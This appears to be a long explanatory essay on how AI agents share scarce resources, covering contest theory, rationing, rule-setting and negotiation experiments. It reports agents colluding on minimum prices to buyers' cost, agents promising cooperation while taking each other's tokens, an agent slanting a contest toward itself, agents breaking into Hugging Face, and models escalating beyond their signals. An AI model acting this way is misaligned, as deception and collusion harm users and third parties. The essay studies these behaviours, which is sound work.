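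When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude in the first round. One wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the group had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still colluded, using a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

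The public listings board may have partly substituted for a contract, because sellers could see when another seller undercut them and respond in the next round. The server agents had no further rounds after their benchmark in which to respond to each other.

The two agreements also differ in who loses out. Each seller does better under a price floor than in a price war, but the buyers, who have no part in the conversation, pay more. In the bake-off, two of the three agents that made the agreement got nothing from it.

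### A ration ledger in Minecraft

Agents with a common goal have less to fight about, but they still have to decide who gets what when supplies run short. Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes 50 agents that did this in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, build shelters and must eat to survive. Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, ran the test with Olam Labs, which builds environments for groups of agents. All 50 used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. They had three hours and one instruction: "Build a thriving civilization." They could look each other up in a directory, keep files on a shared computer and send each other private messages.

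The run began with a rush for resources much like those in the earlier experiments. Within 90 seconds the agents had cut down almost every tree within reach. Of the run's 34 deaths, 22 happened on the first night, and after that food became the main concern.

The agents responded by building what Y Combinator calls a pseudo-government, with written rules, permits, appointed operators and a ration ledger. An agent called Ada became its leader because it was first in the directory. Others began to message Ada for approval, and Ada wrote a plan for the settlement and put it on the shared computer. In all, the agents sent about 5,900 messages, or roughly one per agent every minute and a half.

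Food requests went to another agent, Ines, who kept the queue in a shared file and recorded what went in and out of the chests. The queue put agents in immediate danger first and the badly injured next. Orla was at the top, with 1.4 health points out of 20 and a note that read "Highest urgency but remote". When Lorcan's food level dropped to 3 out of 20, Ines approved one cooked cod from a particular chest and told Lorcan to eat it, confirm the new hunger level and leave the other fish alone. Ines also told Lorcan to avoid optional mining afterwards, since work makes a player hungry again.

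Ada's rules dealt with several ways rationing can go wrong. Agents were to collect food from a chest reserved for them by name and never to throw it into a crowd, where any bystander could pick it up. Ines was to mark an agent as served only after confirming that it had received and eaten the food. The agents logged deposits and allocations so that nobody claimed the same food twice. Like the fishers of Alanya, they had a rule for who went next and a way to check that the right agent got the food.

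The ledger also let an agent that had lost track of earlier messages look up who had eaten. But the entries depended on the agents' own reports, and the file carried a warning that its figures were "not live". Agents with a common goal have little reason to exaggerate their hunger, but agents serving different users would have one, as Maya's agent did under the proportional rule.

In the token-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, large teams often failed because no agent decided whose jobs should stop. In Minecraft, Ada and Ines took on that role without anyone outside the group appointing them. The common goal probably helped, since no agent had to tell its user that someone else had priority. The directory may also have helped, because it gave 50 identical agents an obvious candidate for leader. The models differed too, so the comparison cannot show which of these factors mattered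 most.

It is hard to tell from a single run with no comparison group whether the rationing helped, but it coincided with a retreat from the researchers' original goal of a thriving civilisation, which the agents never achieved. After the third night, Ada ordered the others to stop optional digging, building and distant scouting and to wait in lit shelters until they had short tasks to do. The agents had organised themselves around staying alive, even though an agent that died soon came back to life and lost only the equipment it was carrying.

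### Five agents and a pool of tokens

The blogger snats removed the common goal in *The agents, they just want to talk*. Five copies of GPT-5.6 each had the objective "to live as long as possible" and a budget of tokens to live on. They could draw more tokens from a common pool and could read and write files in a shared folder. The instructions told them to watch for new tasks, but none came. The experiment was meant to reproduce, on a small scale, how OpenAI's agents had organised themselves before they broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

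In the first version, each agent started with 5,000 tokens and the pool with 2,000. The pool gained another 1,000 after a minute and then every five minutes, or 200 tokens per agent each time, which is about 150 words. The first agent to notice the pool raced to claim what was in it. Later the agents began leaving notes for each other and trying to collaborate. Writing a note used up tokens and so slightly shortened the agent's life, though reading one did not.

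The second version went worse. Each agent started with 2,000 tokens, and all messages went into one file, signed with the sender's name. Again the quickest agents took everything in the pool. Then the agents discovered that they could also use the command for drawing on the pool to take tokens from another agent by entering its name. snats noticed this bug and left it in without telling the agents. The agents kept announcing that they would collaborate while they took each other's tokens. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another.

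These results don't show that signed messages make agents treacherous, because snats made other changes between the two versions. Snats also cut the starting budgets by more than half and replaced random 64-character names with simple ones such as "agent-1", which made it much easier to name a victim. The test was informal, with no count of how often each outcome occurred. Even in the friendlier version, snats describes notes and attempts to collaborate but no fixed shares or ledger.

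Anthropic has suggested that a central forum where agents can agree on protocols might remedy the flood of requests in its job-queue experiment. It expects the effect to depend on how the agents are prompted, what motivates them and how inclined the model is to collaborate. The token pool gives some reason for that caution, since all five agents had a forum and, in the second version, made promises there while breaking them.

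### When someone appoints a rule-maker

A developer can have a separate model design the rules rather than leave this to the agents. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, tried this with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, as both the players and the designer. The designer could see each player's private information. It could add a statement to one or both players' instructions and change how many rounds of messages they exchanged before acting, but it could not change the payoffs. The prompt described it as a "conservative game designer", with instructions not to suggest unnecessary changes.

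One of the tests was the game of chicken, which Maya's and Tom's agents also play if their contract sets the fine for grabbing between 1 and 2. The game has two equilibria in which one agent grabs and the other yields, and the agents have to settle which of them grabs.

Huh and Mohapatra told their players to reach one of these two equilibria. The players exchanged sensible messages that generally aimed at one, but they struggled to carry it out, even with several rounds of talk. Adding a designer did not solve the problem until Huh and Mohapatra fine-tuned the system, which means training it further on examples from the games. The players then converged fully on an equilibrium, with "surprisingly minimal" additions from the designer.

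A short statement may be enough because the players mainly lack a way to decide who yields. A benchmark can also provide one, as it did for the server agents. But Huh and Mohapatra trained their system to reach an equilibrium that the players already had instructions to look for, so the result is weak evidence that a designer could persuade agents whose users want different things. Gemma 3 12B is also far less capable than Mythos 5, and a current model might not need such training.

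A prisoner's dilemma came closer to a real conflict of aims. One player's objective was the Nash equilibrium, in which both defect. The other player wanted an efficient outcome, one that nobody can improve on without making someone worse off. Training alone moved them towards defection. With a tuned designer, they reached the solution with the highest payoff for both, although this was not the first player's objective. They did much the same without a designer when each could see the other's objective, so in this game that information seems to have been as useful as the designer.

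Unlike the Rust agent, an appointed designer has no user competing for the resource, but whoever appoints it decides its goals and what it can change. Giving an agent a title may achieve little by itself. In some of the swarms that Anthropic told to build a game, the prompt made one agent the CEO and instructed the others to take assignments from it. The games were as bad as those from swarms that had formed their own teams. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the CEO's lack of real power, since it could not cancel work or control a budget. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Ada had only a place at the top of a list, and the leads in the token-budget experiment helped even when they could only advise. Anthropic also attributes the poor games partly to the models' bad taste, which a hierarchy would not fix.

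A hierarchy can work on a very large scale when every agent has the same goal. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic made one agent the lead and told it to divide the work among 999 helpers, but otherwise left the team to organise itself. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. This rule for dividing up tasks is easy to accept because an agent that finds a task taken can pick another and still serve the common goal.

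The machine the agents worked on was one shared resource that could have caused trouble. In earlier runs, all the agents used a single machine, and the researchers had to stop or restart more than half of the 100-agent runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the run with 1,000 agents, they gave each agent its own machine.

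## How does a contest divide a resource, and what does it cost?

When agents received the night's hours in proportion to their requests, Maya's agent gained by asking for twice what it could use, because it gave up nothing to ask for more. In a contest, each agent spends money, tokens or working time to compete and gets none of it back, whatever share it receives. This discourages exaggeration, but the spending can use up much of the value of what the agents are competing for.

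### The proportional rule

In the simplest contest, an agent's share of the resource is its own bid divided by the sum of all the bids:

$$s_i=\frac{x_i}{x_1+x_2+\cdots+x_n}$$

Here $x_i$ is the bid of agent $i$, and $n$ is the number of agents. An agent that bids 30 when the others bid a total of 70 has a share of 30%.

If the resource is indivisible, like a server that can run only one version of a program, this share is the agent's chance of winning all of it. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking. Rent-seeking means spending money to win an advantage, such as a monopoly, instead of producing anything. If the resource is divisible, like computing hours, the agent receives 30% of it. This version is the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed in 1997 for sharing network capacity. Engineers have also used it to allocate computing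 resources in several distributed systems, according to *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015).

*Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games* (Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton, 2013) points out that the two versions have the same equilibrium if players care only about their average earnings. One calculation therefore covers both, as long as every part of a divisible resource is worth the same to its user.

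### What equal agents spend

Suppose the whole resource is worth $V$ to each agent. An agent that bids $x$ when the others bid $Y$ in total can expect a payoff of

$$\frac{x}{x+Y}\,V-x.$$

A higher bid increases the agent's share, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The agent should stop when one more unit of spending would bring in exactly one more unit of value. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero gives this condition:

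$$\frac{Y}{(x+Y)^2}\,V=1.$$

In equilibrium, identical agents all bid the same amount $b$. The others then bid $Y=(n-1)b$ and the total is $nb$, so

$$\frac{(n-1)b}{n^2b^2}\,V=1, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad b=\frac{(n-1)V}{n^2}.$$

When three agents compete for a prize worth 100, each spends 22.2. Together they spend 66.7, or two thirds of the prize's value. Each agent can expect a third of the prize, or 33.3, which leaves 11.1 after subtracting its bid. If the agents had agreed to split the prize equally, each would have kept the full 33.3.

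This is another social dilemma. If all three halved their bids to 11.1, their shares would stay the same and each would net 22.2. But one of them could then raise its bid to 24.9, take 53% of the prize and net about 28.

Adding agents makes the contest more wasteful. Each agent bids less, but the sum of their bids rises towards the full value of the prize. Economists call this rent dissipation. The table shows the equilibrium for a prize worth 100.

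| Agents | Each spends | All spend together | Each nets | Each would get from an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

Corchón's *The theory of contests* works out how many contestants join when anyone can enter and each could earn a fixed amount elsewhere. If the prize is worth 100 and other work would earn each agent's user 4, agents keep joining until there are five, since a sixth would bring everyone's earnings below 4. The five agents together spend 80 to win the 100.

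A designer can reduce the waste by making the outcome depend less on spending. If shares are proportional to the square roots of the bids, for example, an agent that bids four times as much as a rival gets only twice the rival's share. Corchón's more general formula shows that each of the three agents would then spend 11.1 instead of 22.2.

In a bake-off, the agent whose version scores best takes everything, and agents can keep producing new versions until they have one they like. *Search Contests* (2026) models such a competition, in which each contestant pays for every attempt and decides when to stop. If three agents pay 1 per attempt and the prize is worth 100, each keeps trying until it has an attempt in the top 3% of what it could produce. That takes each agent about 33 attempts on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize and none can expect to gain anything.

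### When one user values the resource more

Now suppose the whole night of computing is worth 100 to Tom and 50 to Maya, and every hour is equally useful. Each agent's best bid still satisfies the condition above, but with its own user's value. If $T$ and $M$ are the bids of Tom's and Maya's agents, then

$$100M=(T+M)^2=50T.$$

Tom's agent therefore bids twice as much as Maya's. Replacing $T$ with $2M$ gives $100M=9M^2$, so Maya's agent bids 11.1 and Tom's bids 22.2. Tom gets two thirds of the night, worth 66.7 to him, and nets 44.4. Maya gets one third, worth 16.7 to her, and nets 5.6. An equal split would have given Tom 50 and Maya 25, so the contest leaves both worse off, even though Tom gets more of the night.

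Corchón shows that the user with the higher value does better in such a contest than in an equal split only if that value is more than about 2.41 times the other user's. If the night were worth only 30 to Maya, Tom would net 59, more than the 50 he would get from an equal split, and Maya would net 1.6 instead of 15.

Users who place a low value on the resource may get nothing. Tom's and Maya's agents bid 33.3 between them, so a third agent's first unit of spending would buy about 3% of the night. If the whole night is worth less than 33.3 to the third agent's user, that 3% is worth less than the unit spent, and the agent should not bid. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives a general formula for which contestants drop out.

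### Payments and wasted effort

Whether the contest between Tom and Maya is worth having depends on what happens to the 33.3 that their agents bid. The contest gives more of the night to Tom, who values it more, so the hours are worth 83.3 to the two users together, compared with 75 under an equal split. If the bids are payments to the server's operator, the operator gains the 33.3 and the contest creates 8.3 more value than the equal split, although Tom and Maya are worse off. If the bids are work that nobody can use, the 33.3 is lost and the contest leaves 50, which is 25 less than the equal split.

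The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue with requests were in a wasteful contest, since the requests served only to compete for a place. Corchón argues that a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would stop many contests like this, but might subsidise those that produce something useful, such as research.

A bake-off falls somewhere in between. When three agents each build a full backend and the group keeps only one, the work on the other two is wasted, but the group needed one backend anyway. If each backend takes 20 units of resources to build, the contest uses 40 more than choosing one builder in advance. It is worth holding only if the best of the three is likely to be worth over 40 units more than the one the group would have chosen. That may be true if nobody can tell beforehand which language will perform best.

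A contest also needs entries that differ, and agents built on one model may produce much the same thing. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. A contest among such agents uses as many resources as any other but gives the judge less to choose from.

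A contest in which bids are payments can also show who values the resource most, since those who value it more bid more in equilibrium. In *Inference Auctions*, Harris, Prasad and colleagues (2026) designed an auction for the computing capacity that runs language models, a resource that agents use constantly. When demand exceeds capacity, a provider must decide whose requests to serve first. Providers now sell priority in a few fixed-price tiers, which group users with different tolerances for delay.

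Users in this auction bid for faster service, and the pricing gives them a reason to bid truthfully, whereas under the proportional rule Tom's agent bids 22.2 for a night worth 100. Harris and colleagues also built an agent that takes a budget from its user and adjusts its bids over time. In their experiments, the auction increased the total value to users while keeping the speed of SGLang, a leading system for serving language models.

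### How much value selfish bidding can lose

The Kelly mechanism gave Tom only two thirds of the night, although giving him all of it would have produced the most value. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) derives the largest possible loss of this kind.

The operator in their model charges everyone the same price per unit, equal to the sum of the bids divided by the capacity. If users take this price as given and ignore their own effect on it, the mechanism allocates the resource in the most valuable way possible, as Kelly had shown. But a user with a large share can see that a higher bid would raise the price of everything it buys, so it holds back. If $d$ is the user's allocation, $C$ the capacity and $p$ the price, the user stops bidding when

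$$\text{value of one more unit}\times\left(1-\frac{d}{C}\right)=p.$$

A user with a tiny share pays almost what another unit is worth to it, while a user with half the capacity stops raising its bid when the price is half of what another unit is worth to it.

Johari and Tsitsiklis proved that the resulting allocation always achieves at least three quarters of the greatest possible total value. They also found that it comes closest to this limit when one user values each unit at 1 and a great many small users value each unit at about ½. If the capacity is 1, giving everything to the first user would achieve the greatest total, which is 1. In equilibrium that user takes only half and the small users share the rest, so the total is ½ + ¼ = ¾. Tom and Maya's contest loses less, achieving 83.3 out of a possible 100.

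The guarantee applies to the value of the allocation and does not subtract the bids, which go to the operator. If three agents value the resource equally, the Kelly mechanism loses no value by this measure, even though the agents spend two thirds of its value on their bids. The proof also requires that each extra unit be worth no more than the one before. The token-budget jobs in the experiment by Paliskara and colleagues were worth nothing until they finished, so the guarantee would not cover them.

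It also assumes that the bidders know enough about each other to reach an equilibrium. For bidders who are uncertain about each other's values, Caragiannis and Voudouris (2014), in *Welfare guarantees for proportional allocations*, proved a weaker guarantee of half the greatest possible value. If bidders also have limited budgets, the guarantee is somewhere between 36% and 50% of a benchmark that accounts for those budgets. A low bid may mean that a bidder does not need the resource or cannot afford it, and the mechanism treats both cases the same way.

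### How people and language models bid

People usually spend more in contests than the equilibrium predicts. Fallucchi and colleagues had groups of three play 60 contests in a row. When one player won the whole prize and players saw only their own results, average spending in the later contests was still 67% above equilibrium. At that rate, a group would spend about 111 on a prize worth 100. Showing players what the others had spent and earned brought spending down to about 13% above equilibrium.

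When the players divided the prize in proportion to their spending, the same information had the opposite effect. Spending settled near equilibrium when players saw only their own results, but about 20% above it when they saw everyone's. As long as the group spends less than the prize is worth, the player who spends most also earns most, so copying the top earner pushes spending up. Agents that copy whatever worked for others could make the same mistake.

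Larger groups overspend more. In *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, Chowdhury and Marini (2023) reanalysed data from 30 studies and found that overspending relative to equilibrium rose by about 20 percentage points with each additional player. They also found more overspending in contests played only once. They caution that the pooled data fall short of the usual standards for combining studies.

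There is much less evidence on language models. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published comparisons of people and language models in Tullock contests. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents play the Kelly mechanism, but without a human comparison group. All the agents used Google's Gemini Pro. Each ran in a separate session and could not message the others. In every round, the software collected the bids, calculated the results and reported them back.

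The outcome depended heavily on the prompt. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to maximise their total payoff over many rounds changed their bids very slowly, and where they ended up depended on their first moves. Under a third prompt, agents were told that if they all lowered their bids "by the same factor", they would keep their shares and pay less. They were also told to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from others and punish high ones. These agents approached the bids that gave them the highest combined payoff.

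In one of these games, the capacity was worth 2 to the first agent, which in equilibrium would bid 0.5 and earn 0.5. In an early round, it bid 0.1 and its opponent bid 0.2, so it got only a third of the capacity but still earned 0.57. It decided to keep bidding 0.1, reasoning that both would earn 0.9 if the opponent also bid 0.1. To maximize its own immediate payoff against a bid of 0.2, it would have bid about 0.43 and earned 0.94.

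The second game was a Cournot game, in which each agent chooses how much to take and the price per unit rises with the total. Two agents began at the equilibrium of 5 units each. One cut its take to 4, the other followed a round later, and by the fifth round both took 3.75, the amount that maximised their combined payoff. When the researchers made an agent's opponent take more, the agent retaliated by taking 5 again. It returned to 3.75 after they made the opponent cut back. Cooperation weakened towards the end of the game, and in the last round an agent made the most selfish choice available.

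Yao and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the agents' concern for fairness, which they found in the agents' written reasoning. They describe it with a modified payoff,

$$V_i=\pi_i+\theta_i\sum_{j\ne i}\hat{\pi}_{i,j}-\frac{\gamma_i}{2}\sum_{j\ne i}(x_i-x_j)^2,$$

where $\pi_i$ is the agent's own payoff and $\hat{\pi}_{i,j}$ is its estimate of agent $j$'s payoff. The weight $\theta_i$ measures how much it cares about the others' payoffs, and $\gamma_i$ how much it dislikes choosing a different amount from theirs. An agent that does not know what the others value assumes that they are like itself. In the Cournot game, the first agent's estimated $\theta$ rose from 0.4 in the second round to 1 in the fifth, which means that it weighed the other's payoff as heavily as its own.

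Two further results fit this explanation. When agents in larger groups could see only the total of everyone's choices, they behaved erratically and did not cooperate, although the total was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs. And when one agent valued the resource much more than the other, both suddenly switched to selfish play. But each choice gives only one number from which to estimate two weights, so the estimates rest partly on assumptions, such as that $\theta$ falls to zero after a betrayal. The prompt for the Kelly game also gave the agents the whole cooperative strategy, including the punishments, so the result shows that they can carry out such a strategy but is weak evidence that they would think of it themselves.

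The agents' cooperation may not benefit everyone. Yao and colleagues count the bids as a loss, which is right if bids are wasted effort. If bids are payments, low bids mostly take money from the operator, much as a price floor among sellers takes it from buyers. Fairness can also defeat the purpose of the contest. Agents that valued the resource slightly differently still chose similar amounts, so the user who needed it more would not get more of it.

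### Agreeing on a limit

Agents could instead agree on a maximum bid before the contest starts. If the three agents competing for a prize worth 100 could bid no more than 5, each would bid 5 and net 28.3 instead of 11.1. An experiment with people indicates that a limit also helps if the agents will need to work together later.

In *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), groups of three players alternated between a joint project and a contest for power. In the project, each player could take a safe 60 points or cooperate. If all three cooperated and had equal power, each got 110, but a player who cooperated alone got 40. In the contest, players spent points to gain power, which determined each player's share of the gains from the next project. Players who already had more power got more from each point they spent, so a small lead could grow quickly.

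With no limit on contest spending, players cooperated 29% of the time. A limit of 10 points raised cooperation to 73%. With a limit of 50, the rate was 37%, which was not a statistically significant difference from having no limit. Without a low limit, players spent heavily in the first round, power became unequal, and cooperation then broke down.

In another version, players voted before each game on whether to have a limit. If a majority wanted one, each player proposed a figure and the middle proposal became the limit. Groups chose to have a limit about three quarters of the time. The average limit fell from 26.2 points to 0.4 as players gained experience. Players cooperated 63% of the time in games with an agreed limit and 27% in games without one.

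Some of this gap may exist because groups already inclined to cooperate were more likely to vote for a limit. That cannot explain the effect of the 10-point limit, which the researchers imposed on every group in that version of the experiment. In both versions the software refused any bid above the limit, so the players never had to trust each other to respect it.

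## Who gains when a participant writes the rules?

Outsiders set most of the rules in these contests, and the participants chose only their bids. Agents that meet on a server may have no outsider to set the rules, so one of them has to propose a rule, and that agent serves its own user. In Anthropic's server experiment, the Rust agent proposed a contest that it expected Rust to win. A proposer can gain by choosing the measure, by knowing more than its rivals about who will do well on it, or by moving before they do. It can also gain by negotiating better or having more rights over the resource, which would help it under almost any rule.

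### Choosing the measure

Suppose the three agents have finished their versions of the server and scored them out of ten on four measures. The scores here are invented, and higher is always better.

| | Speed | Memory | Build time | Ease of change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rust** | 10 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 25 |
| **Go** | 7 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| **TypeScript** | 4 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 25 |

Rust wins a contest on speed and memory, with 19 points to Go's 14 and TypeScript's 7. Go wins if all four scores are added up, and TypeScript wins if only ease of change counts. All of these contests can be objective, in the sense that anyone could repeat the tests and get the same scores, but the choice of what to test slants the result.

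There are 15 ways to choose one or more of the four measures and add up the scores. Go wins under eight of them, Rust under four and TypeScript under two, and all three tie when only speed and ease of change count. So each agent can find at least two scoring rules that make its language win. Unequal weights give a proposer more ways to favor its own language. Rust wins whenever speed and memory together count for more than 80% of the score, and its agent could easily argue that a busy server needs such a weighting.

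A proposer can also bias a contest without changing the measure. A short deadline, for example, would hurt Rust because its builds are slow. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), changing only rules such as who moves when and who can communicate affected what groups of agents ended up with, even though their preferences, payoff instructions and identities stayed the same.

The wording of a proposal may also matter. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) compares how people and language models judge divisions of resources. It found that a model's criterion of fairness depends mostly on what it is asked to decide, and much less on the division itself. When asked whether to accept a trade, models consider its value to them. An agent's rivals might therefore answer differently if it asks whether they prefer a contest to more fighting than if it asks whether the contest is fair.

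### Why rivals accept a slanted contest

Suppose the server is worth 90 to the user whose agent wins it, and entering a contest costs each agent 6 in work. If the agents keep fighting, each can expect 10. An agent whose chance of winning the contest is $p$ should accept it if

$$90p-6\ge 10, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p\ge\frac{16}{90}\approx 18\%.$$

The two rivals need about a 36% combined chance of winning to expect 10 each, the same as from fighting. The proposer can therefore design a contest that it has a 64% chance of winning, which gives it an expected payoff of 52. The contest raises the three agents' combined expected payoff from 30 to 72, and the proposer gets all of the extra 42.

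More generally, if there are $n$ agents, the prize is worth $V$, entry costs $c$ and each agent's disagreement outcome is $d$, the proposer can claim a chance of at most

$$1-(n-1)\,\frac{d+c}{V}.$$

The worse the fight is for the rivals, the more the proposer can take, because a player with a veto compares the proposal with the status quo, here the fight, rather than with the fairest possible proposal. If the rivals expected nothing from the fight, each would accept a 7% chance, and the proposer could claim 87%. If they expected 24, each would insist on a third, which leaves no room to slant the proposal. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) credits Romer and Rosenthal (1978) with the founding work on proposers who set the agenda.

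The number of agents that must agree also matters. On the server, any agent could restart the fight, so all three had to accept. If two of the three votes were enough to bind everyone, the proposer would need only one ally. It could give that ally an 18% chance, keep 82% and leave the third agent with nothing.

A proposer may ask for less than the maximum because it cannot be sure how little its rivals will accept. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) points out that a proposer has to predict how bargaining would continue after a rejection, which is hard even under simple rules. A proposer that may have predicted wrongly has reason to offer a more equal split. In the example, an agent that claims 60% instead of 64% gives up 4. If its rivals turn out to expect 12 from the fight instead of 10, they will still accept the smaller claim, but they would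 have rejected the larger one and the proposer would have lost 42.

### What a proposal reveals

The Rust agent also risked revealing private information to the others through its proposal. Myerson (1983) described this dilemma in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*. A designer that wants to keep its private information secret must not let it influence the choice of mechanism, even though that information may affect which mechanism the designer prefers.

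Suppose the Rust agent has privately tested its build. A good build would win a speed contest 80% of the time and a poor one 20%, and its rivals think good and poor builds are equally likely. If the rivals learn nothing from the proposal, they put Rust's chance of winning at 50% and their own at 25% each. They accept because 25% is above 18%, and if its build is good, the Rust agent can expect 66.

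An agent with a poor build, however, would expect only 12 from a speed contest. It would do better to propose drawing lots, which is free to enter and gives everyone an expected 30. Rivals who realise this can infer that an agent proposing a speed contest has a good build, and that they each have only a 10% chance of winning. They should then refuse, and the agent with the good build would have done better to offer them a better chance of winning.

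Myerson's answer is a theory of "inscrutable" mechanism selection. The proposer offers the same mechanism whatever it knows, and uses its private information only inside the mechanism. For example, it might give its test results in confidence to a neutral judge, who uses them according to a rule fixed in advance. *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022) shows that this approach can fail when a participant proposes to replace a game that is already under way. The proposer may then gain by revealing information through its proposal. For example, an agent that is winning a fight might want its rivals to know how strong it is.

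This problem was probably small in the bake-off. The three agents were copies of one model and presumably all knew that Rust has a reputation for speed, so the others learned little about Rust's chances from the proposal. The Rust agent searched privately for a measure that looked neutral, but the others could have guessed that too. They still had reason to accept the proposal if they expected little from the fight.

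A designer can sometimes hide the mechanism. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes how a seller could commit to a rule without publishing it, since a published rule may let buyers work out the seller's costs. The seller sends a message that fixes the rule and lets a buyer verify that taking part will not leave it worse off and that honesty is its best strategy. Agents could use this method to protect their users' secrets. But in the server example, it would only assure the rivals that they can expect at least 10, and they still could not tell whether the proposer was taking the other 42.

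### Binding first in a game of Chicken

In the cases so far, the rivals could refuse the proposal. But if an agent can bind itself before they act, their best choice may be to give way. Maya's and Tom's agents face this situation if their contract fines an agent 1.5 for grabbing, because the fine turns their dilemma into a game of Chicken.

| | Tom's agent restrains | Tom's agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
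| **Maya's agent restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| **Maya's agent grabs** | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Besides the two equilibria in which only one agent grabs, the game has a third in which both choose at random, as *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) notes in describing its test games. In this third equilibrium, each agent would grab half the time, and each user would get 1.5 on average. Both agents would grab, and so crash, a quarter of the time.

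Now suppose Maya's agent starts a program that will grab the night whatever happens, and proves to Tom's agent that nobody can stop it. Tom gets 0 if his agent restrains itself and −0.5 if it grabs, so it should restrain itself, and Maya gets 3.5. If Tom's agent had bound itself first, Tom would get 3.5 and Maya 0. If both agents start such programs before seeing the other's, each user gets −0.5.

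Racing to bind first is therefore risky. If the agents are equally fast and never bind at the same moment, each user gets 3.5 half the time and nothing the other half. That averages 1.75, slightly more than the 1.5 from choosing at random. But if the chance that both agents bind at once is above 11%, racing is worse for both users than choosing at random. Copies of one model that start together and reason alike could easily bind at once more often than that.

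Current models can reason about commitment. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Gemini in 71% and GPT-5.2 in 62%. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels they went further than its signals 70% of the time. Going further than signalled would be a poor way to play Chicken, because a rival can give way only to a threat it knows about.

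### Being first with an offer

A first offer can have an advantage even when it isn't binding. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor and businesses' agents sent them offers. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first offer. GPT-4.1 had the weakest preference for the first offer, but when hiring contractors it still chose it 60% of the time and the third only 13%.

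The agents apparently took the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. The order of search results made little difference to the strongest models, which chose the first, second and third about equally often. Longer lists made some agents choose worse. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65% for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with more results contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early offers.

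If agents treat proposed rules the way these agents treated restaurant offers, the fastest proposer will usually get its rule. That is uncertain, because a bad rule may harm an agent much more than a bad restaurant offer, and the models are a year or more old. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had even weaker models write laws for dilemmas in AI governance. In each round, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, with points for a winning rule. The first proposer's rule won in 12% of runs with ten different models and in 25% of runs with five copies of the same model. Chance alone would give about 10% in a group of ten and 20% in a group of five, so neither group shows much of an advantage for the first proposer, although Hota and Jokinen take the results as a sign that being first matters more among identical agents.

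The difference may arise because the agents in NomicLaw could compare all the proposals before they voted, while the shopping agents could buy as soon as one offer came in. If so, agents could remove most of the first proposer's advantage by collecting proposals until a fixed time and then reading them all at once.

Collecting proposals would not make the agents equally persuasive. In NomicLaw's mixed groups, DeepSeek-R1 won 21 of 120 rounds, while Llama 3 and Gemma 3 won one each. These agents had no users to protect or resources to win, so the results are better evidence of which models argue well than of how models would vote on a rule that could leave their users worse off.

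### Stronger and weaker negotiators

The best evidence on unequal agents comes from a market with real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. Claude first interviewed each employee about what to trade and at what prices. The agents, each with a $100 budget, then negotiated over Slack without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

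Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest. The employees did not know which model they had.

Employees with Opus made about two more deals on average than those with Haiku. Across all 782 deals in the four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. One broken folding bike sold to the same person for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. All three average differences were statistically significant, but the price estimates may be somewhat too high because Opus agents may also have been better at finding people who wanted to trade.

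The employees hardly noticed the difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to its sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction.

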